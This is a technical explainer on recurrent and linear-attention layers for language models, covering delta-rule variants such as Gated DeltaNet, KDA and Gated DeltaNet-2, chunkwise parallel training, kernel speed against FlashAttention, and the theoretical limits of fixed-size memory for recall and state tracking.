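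$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1}\,(I - b_t k_t k_t^\top) + b_t v_t k_t^\top$$

With $a_t = 1$, this is DeltaNet. With $a_t$ close to 0, the layer starts again from an almost empty state.

Yang and colleagues tested what each part contributes with needle tests from RULER, a benchmark of retrieval and related tasks at chosen context lengths. In each test, the model reads a long text with one fact hidden in it and must give that fact at the end. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

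| Hidden fact and length of text | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated filler, 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays, 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays, 2K | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |

Repeated filler gives a layer almost nothing new to store, so the first test mainly measures how long the layer retains a fact. DeltaNet, whose state never decays, does best, while Mamba-2 loses the passkey. When the filler is essays, the state fills with other material that DeltaNet can't clear. GDN does fairly well in both cases.

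On ordinary text, decay mattered more than the delta rule. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 17.71 for DeltaNet, which has only the delta rule, 16.56 for Mamba-2, which has only decay, and 16.42 for GDN, which has both. Mamba-2 and GDN were also close on six tests of retrieval from real documents, averaging 29.8% and 30.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the small gap on these tests to small models repeating themselves, which causes most of the errors whatever the update rule.

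### RWKV-7, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2

Later designs give the layer finer control over what it removes. RWKV-7, developed at about the same time as GDN, generalises the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{Diag}(a_t) - r_t e_t^\top\big) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Each key channel has its own decay factor. The layer reads the state with the vector $r_t$ and subtracts the result along $e_t$. Neither vector has to match the key $k_t$ under which the layer stores the new value, so the layer can delete one entry and write another in the same step.

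Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced for a model that also keeps some full attention layers, goes back to using the key for all three purposes. It differs from GDN only in having a separate decay factor for each key channel:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,(I - b_t k_t k_t^\top) + b_t v_t k_t^\top$$

KDA is less flexible than RWKV-7 but faster. According to *Kimi Linear*, tying both vectors to the key halves one compute-intensive part of training and removes three further matrix multiplications.

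In KDA, the single number $b_t$ controls both how much old content the layer removes and how much new content it writes. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate the two. Writing $\bar S_t = S_{t-1}\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)$ for the decayed state, their update is

$$S_t = \bar S_t - \big(\bar S_t\,(e_t\odot k_t) - w_t\odot v_t\big)\,k_t^\top$$

The erase gate $e_t$ has one entry per key channel, and the write gate $w_t$ has one per value channel. If all entries of $e_t$ are 1 and all entries of $w_t$ are 0, the layer deletes a value without storing a new one. If all entries of $e_t$ are 0 and all entries of $w_t$ are 1, it adds a value without deleting anything, as plain linear attention does. If all entries of both gates equal $b_t$, the layer is KDA.

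A KDA layer can already imitate part of this, for instance by writing a value of zero to delete an entry. That may be why the write gate seems to matter less than the erase gate. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced the erase gate with a single number per head, perplexity rose from 15.90 to 16.55. Replacing the write gate in the same way raised it only to 16.12.

Gated DeltaNet-2 still builds its erase vector from the key of the new pair. Two later proposals relax this constraint. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) uses separate vectors for erasing and writing, and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) corrects the erase vector by adding a component at right angles to the key.

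### Complex KDA

Complex KDA, by Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, keeps KDA's equation but widens the range of the decay factors to [−1, 1] and of $b_t$ to [0, 2]. At $b_t = 2$, the layer reverses the sign of what the state holds along the key instead of just removing it, which is a reflection. A decay factor of −1 also reflects the state, along one channel. Combining the two reflections gives a rotation. For example, with $b_t = 2$, the key (0.71, 0.71) and decay factors of −1 and 1, the state turns by 90 degrees in a single step.

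These rotations serve the same purpose as Mamba-3's. Siems and colleagues trained one-layer models to track three or four objects as they were shuffled, on sequences of up to 32 steps. Only the version with both wider ranges worked well on much longer sequences, although its accuracy with four objects eventually declined. The changes reduce KDA's speed by 3–4%. The rotations also appeared in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, mainly in the first two layers, without anything added to encourage them.

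### A KDA layer as built

Before the update, the KDA layer in *Kimi Linear* passes the queries, keys and values through a short convolution, like the one in Mamba, and then through a nonlinear function called Swish. It then scales the queries and keys to length one. Each head has 128-dimensional keys and values, so its state is a 128 × 128 matrix.

The layer also computes $b_t$ and the decay factors from the token's vector. For the decay factors, it first reduces the vector to 128 numbers (Gated Linear Attention reduces it to 16). In a layer 7,168 channels wide with 96 heads, this takes 2.5 million parameters, while mapping the vector directly to all the decay factors would take 88 million.

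After updating the state and reading it with the query, the layer normalises each head's output with RMSNorm and multiplies it by an output gate. To compute this gate, the layer also passes the token's vector through a bottleneck, then applies a sigmoid. A final matrix maps the gated output back to the model's width.

*Kimi Linear* tested these additions in a small model with three KDA layers to each attention layer. Removing the convolution raised validation perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, and removing the output gate raised it to 5.67. Replacing the gate's sigmoid with Swish, which the original GDN uses, was worse than removing the gate, with a perplexity of 5.81.

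Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses this layer on a large scale. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a convolution over four tokens and 96 KDA heads of dimension 128, so one layer's state holds about 1.6 million numbers, or 6 MiB in 32-bit format. It also lists a lower bound of −5 for the gate. Applied to the logarithm of the decay factor, this bound lets a single token remove up to 99.3% of a channel, compared with about 45% in RWKV-7.

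### How much do the variants differ?

Two studies from 2026 compared purely recurrent models with these layers and ranked them differently. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with states of equal size. *Linear Attention Architectures*, from ETH Zurich, used 350-million-parameter models and 15 billion tokens, and trained each model with two optimisers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The table adds two 1.3-billion-parameter models from Siems and colleagues, who followed Hatamizadeh and colleagues' training recipe. The average covers nine tests of common sense and word prediction.

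| Layer | Perplexity, 1.3B | Average score, 1.3B | Loss, 350M, AdamW | Loss, 350M, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | – | – | 2.382 | 2.334 |
| GDN | 16.40 | 52.07 | 2.433 | 2.397 |
| KDA | 16.81 | 52.28 | 2.347 | 2.290 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 15.90 | 53.11 | 2.452 | 2.415 |
| KDA, run by Siems and colleagues | 15.73 | 54.09 | – | – |
| Complex KDA | 15.78 | 54.06 | – | – |

Gated DeltaNet-2 ranks first of the three layers in the first study but last of the four in the second. The two KDA runs at 1.3 billion parameters also differ by 1.8 points in average score, about twice Gated DeltaNet-2's lead over KDA in the first study. Siems and colleagues used a newer formula for the decay gate, which they think may explain part of the gap. A detail of the gate or the training setup can therefore affect scores more than a change to the update rule.

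The sampling of test questions adds further uncertainty. With the usual sizes of these nine test sets, the average score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The 0.2-point gap between GDN and KDA is therefore weak evidence that either is better, as is the 0.03-point gap between Siems and colleagues' KDA and Complex KDA.

Needle test scores vary even more. In the 2024 paper, GDN found the long identifier in 84.2% of cases at 2K tokens and 27.6% at 4K. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues retrained GDN at the same size and on the same number of tokens, it scored 54.2% at 2K and 60.6% at 4K. A 20-point lead on one needle test is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

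The ETH study trained each model once and advises against reading much into loss differences below about 0.01. KDA's lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 was 0.105 to 0.125, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the implementations may have contributed. Gated DeltaNet-2 does slightly more work per token than KDA yet trained faster, which suggests that the software for the two layers was not equally well optimised. The learning rate also matters. In short runs, GDN did best with AdamW at a learning rate of about 0.001, but the recorded setting for the long runs was 0.0003.

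The case for KDA over GDN is somewhat stronger, because the advantage also appears in larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing GDN with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, which also contained attention layers, lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. That change in loss is still smaller than the difference of 0.028 between two activation functions for the output gate in *Kimi Linear*, calculated from the perplexities it reports.

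Gated DeltaNet-2 also outperformed KDA and Mamba-2 at larger scale. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token, on 300 billion tokens. The models had a few full attention layers and differed only in their recurrent layers. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 62.7%, KDA 61.3% and Mamba-2 60.1%. Its largest gain over KDA was on school mathematics problems, where it scored 79.3% and KDA scored 74.7%. No other group has yet repeated this comparison.

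To isolate the delta rule's effect, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Gated DeltaNet-2 that adds new values without first reading the state. The parameter count, state size and number of gates stayed the same. Perplexity rose from 15.90 to 16.28, and the average on retrieval from real documents fell only from 29.9% to 29.1%. Scores on the needle tests fell more, by 7 to 18 points. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu found that the delta rule's advantage nearly vanishes once models have enough local mixing, so a lack of local mixing may account for part of the delta rule's apparent benefit in other comparisons.

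## How are recurrent models trained on all tokens at once?

A transformer layer can process all tokens of a training text in parallel. In a recurrent layer, the state after token 1,000 depends on the state after token 999, so the simplest way to train it is to go through the text one token at a time, as in decoding. This would leave most of the chip idle. By SemiAnalysis' count, a Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) head with $d$-dimensional keys and values would perform about $7d^2$ operations per token and move about $8d^2$ bytes. That is less than one operation per byte, on chips that could perform hundreds. It would also multiply matrices by single vectors, whereas a GPU gets most of its speed from multiplying large matrices by each other.

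### Why a linear update helps

The older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every step. With a single number as the state, such a step might be $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$, and two steps give

$$h_2 = \tanh\big(w \tanh(w h_0 + x_1) + x_2\big)$$

This doesn't simplify to one step of the same kind, so the chip has to finish the inner step before it can start the outer one. An LSTM has the same problem.

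A linear update such as $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + x_t$ behaves differently:

$$h_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 x_1 + x_2)$$

Two steps together again multiply the old state by a factor and add a fixed term, and the chip can compute the factor and the term before it has $h_0$. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (Park, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes Nvidia's software for these layers, uses the general version of this rule. The state after token $b$ is $S_b = S_a M + H$, where $S_a$ is the state after an earlier token $a$ and neither $M$ nor $H$ depends on $S_a$. This works only if the gates don't depend on the layer's previous output, so it doesn't work for an LSTM, whose gates do.

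### Three forms of the same layer

Linear attention with one decay factor per head has three forms that give the same outputs, apart from rounding. The recurrent form updates the state with $S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ and computes the output as $o_t = S_t q_t$. It needs little arithmetic, but its steps must run one after another.

The parallel form has no state and compares all tokens directly. With the queries, keys, values and outputs of $n$ tokens as the rows of $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$,

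$$O = \big(QK^\top \odot D\big)V, \qquad D_{ti} = \begin{cases} a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{i+1} & i \le t\\ 0 & i > t\end{cases}$$

On the diagonal, $D_{tt} = 1$. The zeros prevent each token's output from depending on later tokens. This method takes only a few large matrix products, but the work grows quadratically with sequence length, as in full attention.

The chunkwise form, which Lightning Attention also uses, applies the parallel form within chunks of $C$ tokens and passes a state from one chunk to the next. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a compromise between the other two, since $C = 1$ gives the recurrent form and $C = n$ gives the parallel form. $C$ is usually 64 or 128. The table counts multiplications for one head, leaving out the decay. The last two columns are for 16,384 tokens, $d = 128$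 and $C = 64$.

| Form | Multiplications | Example | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $2nd^2$ | 0.54 billion | 16,384 |
| Chunkwise | $2nd^2 + 2nCd$ | 0.81 billion | 256 |
| Parallel | $2n^2d$ | 68.7 billion | 1 |

For half as much arithmetic again as the recurrent form, the chunkwise form cuts the number of sequential steps by a factor of 64.

### Four tokens in two chunks

Let $S$ be the state that a chunk receives, and let $g_r = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_r$ be the total decay from the start of the chunk to its $r$-th token. Then

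$$o_r = g_r\, S q_r + \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{g_r}{g_i}\,(k_i\cdot q_r)\, v_i, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = g_C\, S + \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{g_C}{g_i}\, v_i k_i^\top$$

In each formula, the first term comes from earlier chunks and the sum comes from the chunk itself. The following example uses a decay factor of 0.5 at every token. Each value is a single number, so the state is one row of two numbers.

| Token | Key | Value | Query | State after the token | Output |
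|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 8 | (1, 0) | (8, 0) | 8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | 4 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 6 | (1, 1) | (2, 7) | 9 |

The last two columns come from the recurrent form. The chunkwise form, with tokens 1 and 2 in one chunk and 3 and 4 in the other, gets the same outputs in four steps:

1. For both chunks at once, compute what each token gets from its own chunk. Tokens 1 and 2 get 8 and 4. Token 3 gets 2, and token 4 gets 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 7.
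2. For both chunks at once, compute what each chunk adds to the state. The first adds 0.5 × 8 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (4, 4), and the second adds (1, 6).
3. Pass the state along. It is (4, 4) after the first chunk and 0.25 × (4, 4) + (1, 6) = (2, 7) after the second.
4. For both chunks at once, add what each token reads from the state its chunk received. Token 3 reads 0.5 × (4, 4) with its query and gets 2, for a total of 4. Token 4 reads 0.25 × (4, 4) and also gets 2, for a total of 9.

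Only the third step is sequential, and it never computes the states after tokens 1 and 3. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, goes through the chunks in reverse order. It needs the state at each chunk boundary, which the software stores or recomputes.

Larger chunks suit the matrix units better but need more arithmetic. Park and colleagues use chunks of 128 tokens for Mamba-2, 64 for Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and only 16 for KDA, because KDA's decay differs between key channels. When a head has a single decay factor, the chip can multiply queries by keys first and then apply the ratio $g_r/g_i$ to the scores. KDA's per-channel factors have to be applied before that multiplication, by multiplying the queries by $g_r$ and dividing the keys by $g_i$, and $1/g_i$ can become enormous. Kimi K3 keeps the logarithm of the decay factor at or above −5, so $1/g_i$ is at most $e^{80}$ after 16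 tokens. That just fits in the chip's 16-bit numbers, which go up to about $e^{88}$. After 32 tokens, it could reach $e^{160}$.

### The associative scan

The rule for merging two steps also allows a different algorithm, the associative scan. Write each token as a pair: the factor that multiplies the old state and the term that the token adds. An earlier pair $(a, X)$ and a later pair $(b, Y)$ combine into

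$$(ab,\; bX + Y)$$

In the example, tokens 1 and 2 combine into (0.25, (4, 4)) and tokens 3 and 4 into (0.25, (1, 6)). Combining these gives (0.0625, (2, 7)), which contains the correct final state. The rule is associative, meaning the grouping doesn't affect the result, so a chip can merge neighbouring tokens, then pairs, then groups of four. A few more merges fill in the states in between. The number of rounds of merging grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

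The drawback of a scan is that it produces a state for every token. For one head with a 128 × 128 state, the states for 16,384 tokens take 512 MiB in 16-bit numbers, while the outputs take 4 MiB. Yang and colleagues note that moving all that data is too slow unless the states are small enough to stay in faster memory.

Mamba, whose state has 16 numbers per channel, is built around that exception. Gu and Dao wrote a fused kernel for it, a single GPU program that performs several operations without returning to main memory between them. The kernel loads the inputs, step sizes and maps into the chip's small, fast memory. There it computes the decay factors, runs the scan and reads out the states, then writes only the outputs back to main memory. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it writes 5,120 numbers per token and layer instead of the 81,920 in the state. The backward pass recomputes the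 states.

Yang and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on one H100. DeltaNet and Gated Linear Attention trained at similar speeds; both process tokens in chunks and so use the GPU's matrix units. DeltaNet trained significantly faster than Mamba.

Newer software applies the merging rule to whole stretches of text. A fused chunkwise kernel goes through the chunks of one head in order, which ties that head to one of the GPU's processors. Nvidia's GB200 has 152 processors, so a layer with 16 heads leaves 89% of them idle when it processes a single text. Softmax attention avoids this because different processors can handle different queries. Park and colleagues cut the text into nine segments, compute $M$ and $H$ for all of them at once, and combine the results in order to get each segment's starting state. They then run the layer on all segments at once. This roughly doubles the arithmetic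 but uses nine times as many processors.

### Why the delta rule is harder

Under the delta rule, each correction depends on the earlier ones. The update is still linear in the state, so a scan would work in principle. But each step now multiplies the old state by a full matrix, $I - b_t k_t k_t^\top$, and merging two steps means multiplying two such matrices. For 128-dimensional keys, that takes about 2.1 million multiplications, while combining two decay factors takes one.

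Yang and colleagues avoid these products by solving for the corrections directly. Call the correction $u_t = b_t(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)$. Without decay, the update becomes $S_t = S_{t-1} + u_t k_t^\top$, which is plain linear attention with $u_t$ in place of the value. Within a chunk, $S_{t-1}$ is the incoming state $S$ plus the corrections so far, so

$$u_t = b_t\Big(v_t - S k_t - \sum_{i<t} (k_i\cdot k_t)\,u_i\Big)$$

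Each correction depends only on the incoming state and the earlier corrections. With the chunk's corrections as the rows of $U$, this is a triangular system of equations:

$$(I + L)\,U = \mathrm{Diag}(b)\,\big(V - K S^\top\big), \qquad L_{ti} = b_t\,(k_t\cdot k_i)\ \text{ for } i<t$$

All other entries of $L$ are zero. Take the example with overlapping keys again: the layer stores (4, 2) under (1, 0) and (1, 5) under (0.6, 0.8), with full writing strength and an empty state. The system is

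$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}U = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\1&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\-1.4&3.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two outer products gives a state that returns (3.16, 4.28) for the older key and (1, 5) for the newer one, the same values that the step-by-step delta rule gives.

To prepare the chunks in parallel, the software needs to separate the part that depends on $S$. It computes $T = (I+L)^{-1}\mathrm{Diag}(b)$ from the keys and writing strengths alone, then $W = TK$ and $\hat V = TV$. Once the incoming state arrives, the corrections are

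$$U = \hat V - W S^\top$$

The two steps have names from numerical linear algebra. The WY representation expresses the product of all the matrices $I - b_t k_t k_t^\top$ in a chunk as $I - \sum_i w_i k_i^\top$, where the $w_i$ are the rows of $W$, so the software stores one vector per token instead of a full matrix. The UT transform is the formula for $T$, which replaces a token-by-token calculation of $W$ and $\hat V$ with matrix products. Chunks are essential because in a fully parallel version, the triangular matrix would cover the whole text, and the computation required to invert it would grow with the cube of the length.

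Even a small inverse can cause trouble. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlashKDA*, Moonshot's software for KDA, use chunks of 16 tokens and the identity

$$(I+L)^{-1} = (I-L)(I+L^2)(I+L^4)(I+L^8)$$

This is exact, because the 16th power of such a matrix is zero. But Park and colleagues point out that if the keys in a chunk are nearly parallel and the writing strength is close to 1, the entries of $L^8$ can reach 3,432, even though no entry of the inverse exceeds 1. With 16-bit numbers, the rounding errors may not cancel, and the state can then grow until it overflows. They therefore invert small blocks and merge the results.

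FlashKDA uses one kernel to prepare all chunks in parallel and another to carry the state through them. By SemiAnalysis' formulas, it performs about 118,000 operations per token and head, nearly the same as the 115,000 for decoding. But it moves only about 2.9 KB per token instead of 131 KB, so the chip performs about 40 operations per byte moved.

### Measured speed

The standard for comparison is FlashAttention, which computes exact softmax attention in small tiles on the chip and never writes the full table of attention scores to main memory. Its arithmetic still grows quadratically with sequence length, but it uses the matrix units well. Recurrent layers usually run on flash-linear-attention (FLA), an open library.

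According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), FLA's delta-rule kernels become faster than FlashAttention-2 at about 4,000 tokens. It also cites a reported forward-pass time of 1.75 ms at 16,000 tokens, compared with 13.7 ms for FlashAttention-2. In similar results from 2023 and 2024, Gated Linear Attention trained faster beyond 4,096 tokens, and the Mamba-2 layer did so beyond about 2,000.

Öncel, Subakan and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *The Kernel Reality Check*. They timed whole GPT-2 models of up to 774 million parameters on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The linear-attention models used Hedgehog or DiJiang, which have neither decay nor the delta rule, and ran on FLA's kernels. FlashAttention-2 was still faster at 16,000 tokens. The paper extrapolates that linear attention becomes faster only beyond 32,000 tokens.

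| Recurrent model or layer | Task | Tokens | Speed relative to FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 layer | Training | 16K | 6 × |
| FLA delta-rule kernels | Forward pass | 16K | 7.8 × |
| Hedgehog in GPT-2 small | Prefill | 8K | 0.7 × |
| DiJiang in GPT-2 small | Training | 16K | 0.86 × |

Timing whole models brings the ratios closer to 1, because the other layers take the same time in both, but a model with a faster layer would still be faster overall. A likelier reason is that these two methods do extra work. Hedgehog runs queries and keys through small learned networks, and DiJiang applies a frequency transform. Software also matters a great deal, since replacing simple kernels with those from FLA closed 82–85% of the gap between Hedgehog and FlashAttention-2 in prefill at 16,000 tokens.

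For layers with decay or the delta rule, the best estimate of the crossover is 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Counting arithmetic alone would put it much earlier. For FlashKDA it would be about 460 tokens, the text length at which softmax attention with 128-dimensional heads also averages 118,000 operations per token. Recurrent kernels therefore still use the chip less efficiently than FlashAttention. Many of the models in the experiments above were trained on sequences of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, where the choice of layer makes little difference to training speed.

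The crossover may since have moved, because the software is improving quickly. On a fully loaded GB200, Park and colleagues' forward kernels ran 3 to 16 times as fast as FLA's, and their KDA kernel ran about twice as fast as FlashKDA. They didn't time these kernels against softmax attention, which also has newer kernels for these chips. In *ReWY*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the backward pass of the delta-rule layers 1.15 to 1.81 times as fast as FLA on Nvidia GPUs. They treat the triangular system as a single equation when computing gradients, which reduces seven matrix products per chunk to three. But the part they sped up took only 26–31% of the backward pass in a complete KDA model, so even a 1.81-fold speedup would shorten the whole pass by at most 14%.

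## What can a fixed-size memory not do?

A fixed-size memory can't reproduce every possible text once the text is long enough, whatever update rule the layer uses, because there are more possible texts than states the memory can hold. Trained recurrent models start to fail well before that limit, for reasons that depend on their design. However, some recurrent layers are better than attention at tracking a quantity that changes step by step.

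### The counting argument

A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ states. Suppose a model has two bits of memory and reads three binary digits. There are eight possible strings but only four states, so at least two strings leave the memory in the same state. The model behaves the same way after both strings, so it can't repeat both correctly.

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens. Exact copying of all of them therefore requires

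$$V^n \le 2^b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

One Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layer in Merrill and colleagues' Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, each with a 192 × 96 state. Together the states contain 552,960 numbers, or 8.8 million bits in 16-bit format. Identifying a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the layer can hold at most about 530,000 arbitrary tokens. A purely recurrent model with 20 such layers would still have a limit, though it would be 20 times as high.

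A memory of $b$ bits can reproduce at most $2^b$ texts correctly, so the chance of copying a random text of $n$ tokens is at most $2^b/V^n$. Ten tokens past the limit, that chance is at most $10^{-50}$.

Ordinary text is easier to store than random tokens because much of it is predictable. At a loss of 2.7 nats, a token carries $2.7/\ln 2 = 3.9$ bits on average, so with perfect compression the same layer could hold about 2.3 million tokens. The limit matters most for material that is hard to predict, such as identifiers, figures and unfamiliar code.

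A KV cache avoids the limit by growing. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model stores about a million bits for each token, although 17 bits are enough to identify the token. The argument holds only if the question comes after the text. If the question comes first, the model can store the line it needs and ignore the rest.

### Half a million tokens or 96 pairs

Each head in this layer only multiplies its state by the query, so it can store exactly at most as many arbitrary pairs as its keys have dimensions, which is 96. If all 30 heads stored different pairs, the layer could hold 2,880, which is 1/185 of the counting limit.

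The difference comes from how much detail the layer stores about each item. A value consists of 192 16-bit numbers, or 3,072 bits, which is 185 times the 16.6 bits needed to identify a token. Ninety-six values, stored exactly, fill the head's memory completely.

In practice, a head can usefully hold more than 96 pairs by giving up some of this precision, because later layers only need to identify which token a value stands for and can do so despite some noise. But a linear read can't recover half a million token codes packed into the digits of the state. Better update rules, feature maps and training can raise the practical limit, and fine-tuning on copying has already done so for one recurrent model. They can't raise the counting limit, which depends only on the number of bits in the state.

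Trained models often fail even when they have very little to remember. A fact hidden in one of RULER's needle tests takes up only a handful of tokens. Across 24 combinations of needle test and text length, one GDN model in *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) scored from 0% to 100%, averaging 39.6%. A model that scores 0% may well have had enough memory to hold the fact but failed to keep it separate from everything else it stored.

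### Early work on recall and copying

Several papers from 2024 made poor recall the standard objection to recurrent language models. According to Merrill and colleagues, *Zoology*, by Simran Arora and others, attributed most of the gap in loss between linear recurrent models and transformers to in-context recall, which means retrieving a detail from earlier in the input. *Repeat After Me*, by Samy Jelassi and others, and a follow-up paper from Arora's group on a model called *Based* traced the problems with recall and copying to the limited size of the models' state.

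Other proofs extend the argument beyond copying. Ye and colleagues list separations between transformers and recurrent networks on looking up an entry by its position, finding the nearest match, and deciding whether two strings are equal. Testing equality needs only a yes-or-no answer, but the counting argument still applies. When the first string ends, the state must be different for each possible first string, or the model will accept a wrong match.

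Some results favour recurrence. A recurrent network of constant size can check that brackets nested up to a fixed depth match, while a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the text. Transformers with several layers can do it too, so the one-layer limit matters little for real models.

Merrill and colleagues tested recall directly with small models trained on short pieces of code. Each piece defined a list of 4 to 64 bits, and the model had to give the bit at a certain position. The transformer was perfect at every length, but the purely recurrent GDN model got worse as the list grew. The counting limit can't explain this, because a single 16 × 16 state in 16-bit numbers has 4,096 bits and the longest list has only 64. The harder part is storing 64 entries under keys that don't interfere and learning to find the right one.

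Adding recurrent layers doesn't necessarily help. Ye and colleagues studied a chain of table lookups in which each result determines where to look next. The tables appear in reverse order, so a model that reads from left to right sees the table for the last lookup first. With two lookup steps, one full attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers can't solve the task, whereas three full attention layers can. The impossibility proof treats each part of the text as a player who can pass only a limited message to the next, just as a recurrent layer passes on only its state.

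This result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, but it applies only to extremely long texts. For two steps, the theorem requires the number of heads times the head dimension times the bits per number to be at most $n^{1/1024}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. A single 128-dimensional head with 16-bit numbers gives 2,048, so the text would need at least $2^{11264}$ tokens. The theorem therefore rules out a general method, but it doesn't imply failure at any length a model will ever process.

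### Storage outside the state

A recurrent model doesn't have to keep everything in its state. It could write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought, or go back to the source. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, by Kaiyue Wen and others, examined both options. As Ye and colleagues summarise it, chain of thought makes a recurrent network more powerful, but under mild complexity assumptions the network remains exponentially weaker on algorithmic problems than a transformer that also uses chain of thought.

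Notes that a model writes after reading come from its state, so they can't restore a detail the state has lost. Retrieval can restore it by bringing back the original text. Wen's group found that either retrieval or adding some attention to the network can close the theoretical gap with transformers.

With retrieval, the text stays in a file or database, and the model searches it and rereads the relevant passage. The state then only has to hold the question and the passages found so far. The counting limit no longer restricts the system as a whole, because the file grows with the text.

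With retrieval, the total memory again grows with the text, though it can sit on a cheap disk instead of the chip. Each search takes time, and it helps only if the model searches for the right thing. Retrieval therefore works better for answering a question about a named function in a codebase than for finding a contradiction between two remarks that nobody thought to look up. Transformers can use the same tools, so retrieval makes up for a weakness of recurrent models without giving them an advantage.

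### Following a state that changes

State tracking means following something that changes with each step. In a shell game, suppose the ball starts under the first of three cups. If the player swaps the first and second cups and then the second and third, the ball ends up in the third position. If the player makes the same swaps in reverse order, it ends up in the second. A model has to apply the swaps in the right order, and there may be hundreds of them.

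Following a series of swaps is hard for a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and combines tokens within each layer by averaging. Theorists place the problems that transformers can solve without intermediate steps in a class called TC⁰, which contains problems that constant-depth circuits can solve whatever the length of the input. Following swaps of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no fixed-depth transformer can follow such swaps at every length without intermediate steps.

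In *The Illusion of State* (2024), William Merrill and others showed that the recurrent models S4 and Mamba also fall within TC⁰, so recurrence alone isn't enough to escape this limit. Mamba's decay factors only rescale each entry of the state separately, and multiplying these factors gives the same result in any order. Tracking swaps requires an update that moves content from one entry to another.

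#### Parity with the delta rule

Parity, or whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, is simpler to track than a shell game because order doesn't matter. Ordinary decay still can't track it, because multiplying the state by a positive factor never flips its sign. Mamba-3 tracks parity by rotating its state.

If a layer starts with a state of 1 and halves it for every 1 in the input, the state after $m$ ones is $0.5^m$. In the standard half-precision format, this rounds to zero after 25 ones, so odd and even counts then give the same state.

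The delta rule multiplies the old state by $I - b_t k_t k_t^\top$. For a key of length one, this scales whatever the state holds along the key by $1 - b_t$. The matrix multiplies the key itself by the same factor, which makes $1 - b_t$ one of its eigenvalues. In the original DeltaNet, $b_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so this eigenvalue can't be negative. Riccardo Grazzi and others proposed letting $b_t$ go up to 2, which allows eigenvalues down to −1. Complex KDA uses this wider range.

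Merrill and colleagues give an example with the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$:

$$b=1:\ \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right swaps two entries. Let (1, 0) stand for even and (0, 1) for odd. The layer sets $b = 2$ at every 1 and $b = 0$ at every 0, and writes no new value.

| Bit read | State with $b$ up to 2 | State with $b$ up to 1 |
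|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the last column, the layer uses $b = 1$ at every 1 in the input. The first 1 already erases the answer, because (0, 1) would also have become (0.5, 0.5).

With five entries instead of two, a suitable key can swap any two and leave the other three unchanged. A GDN layer with the wider range can therefore track the order of five objects as each token swaps two of them.

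#### How much the advantage is worth

Small trained models behave as the theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues gave models code that reassigned five variables up to 64 times, and asked them for a final value. The GDN model with negative eigenvalues stayed almost perfectly accurate, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. The training examples for all the models revealed some of the intermediate values.

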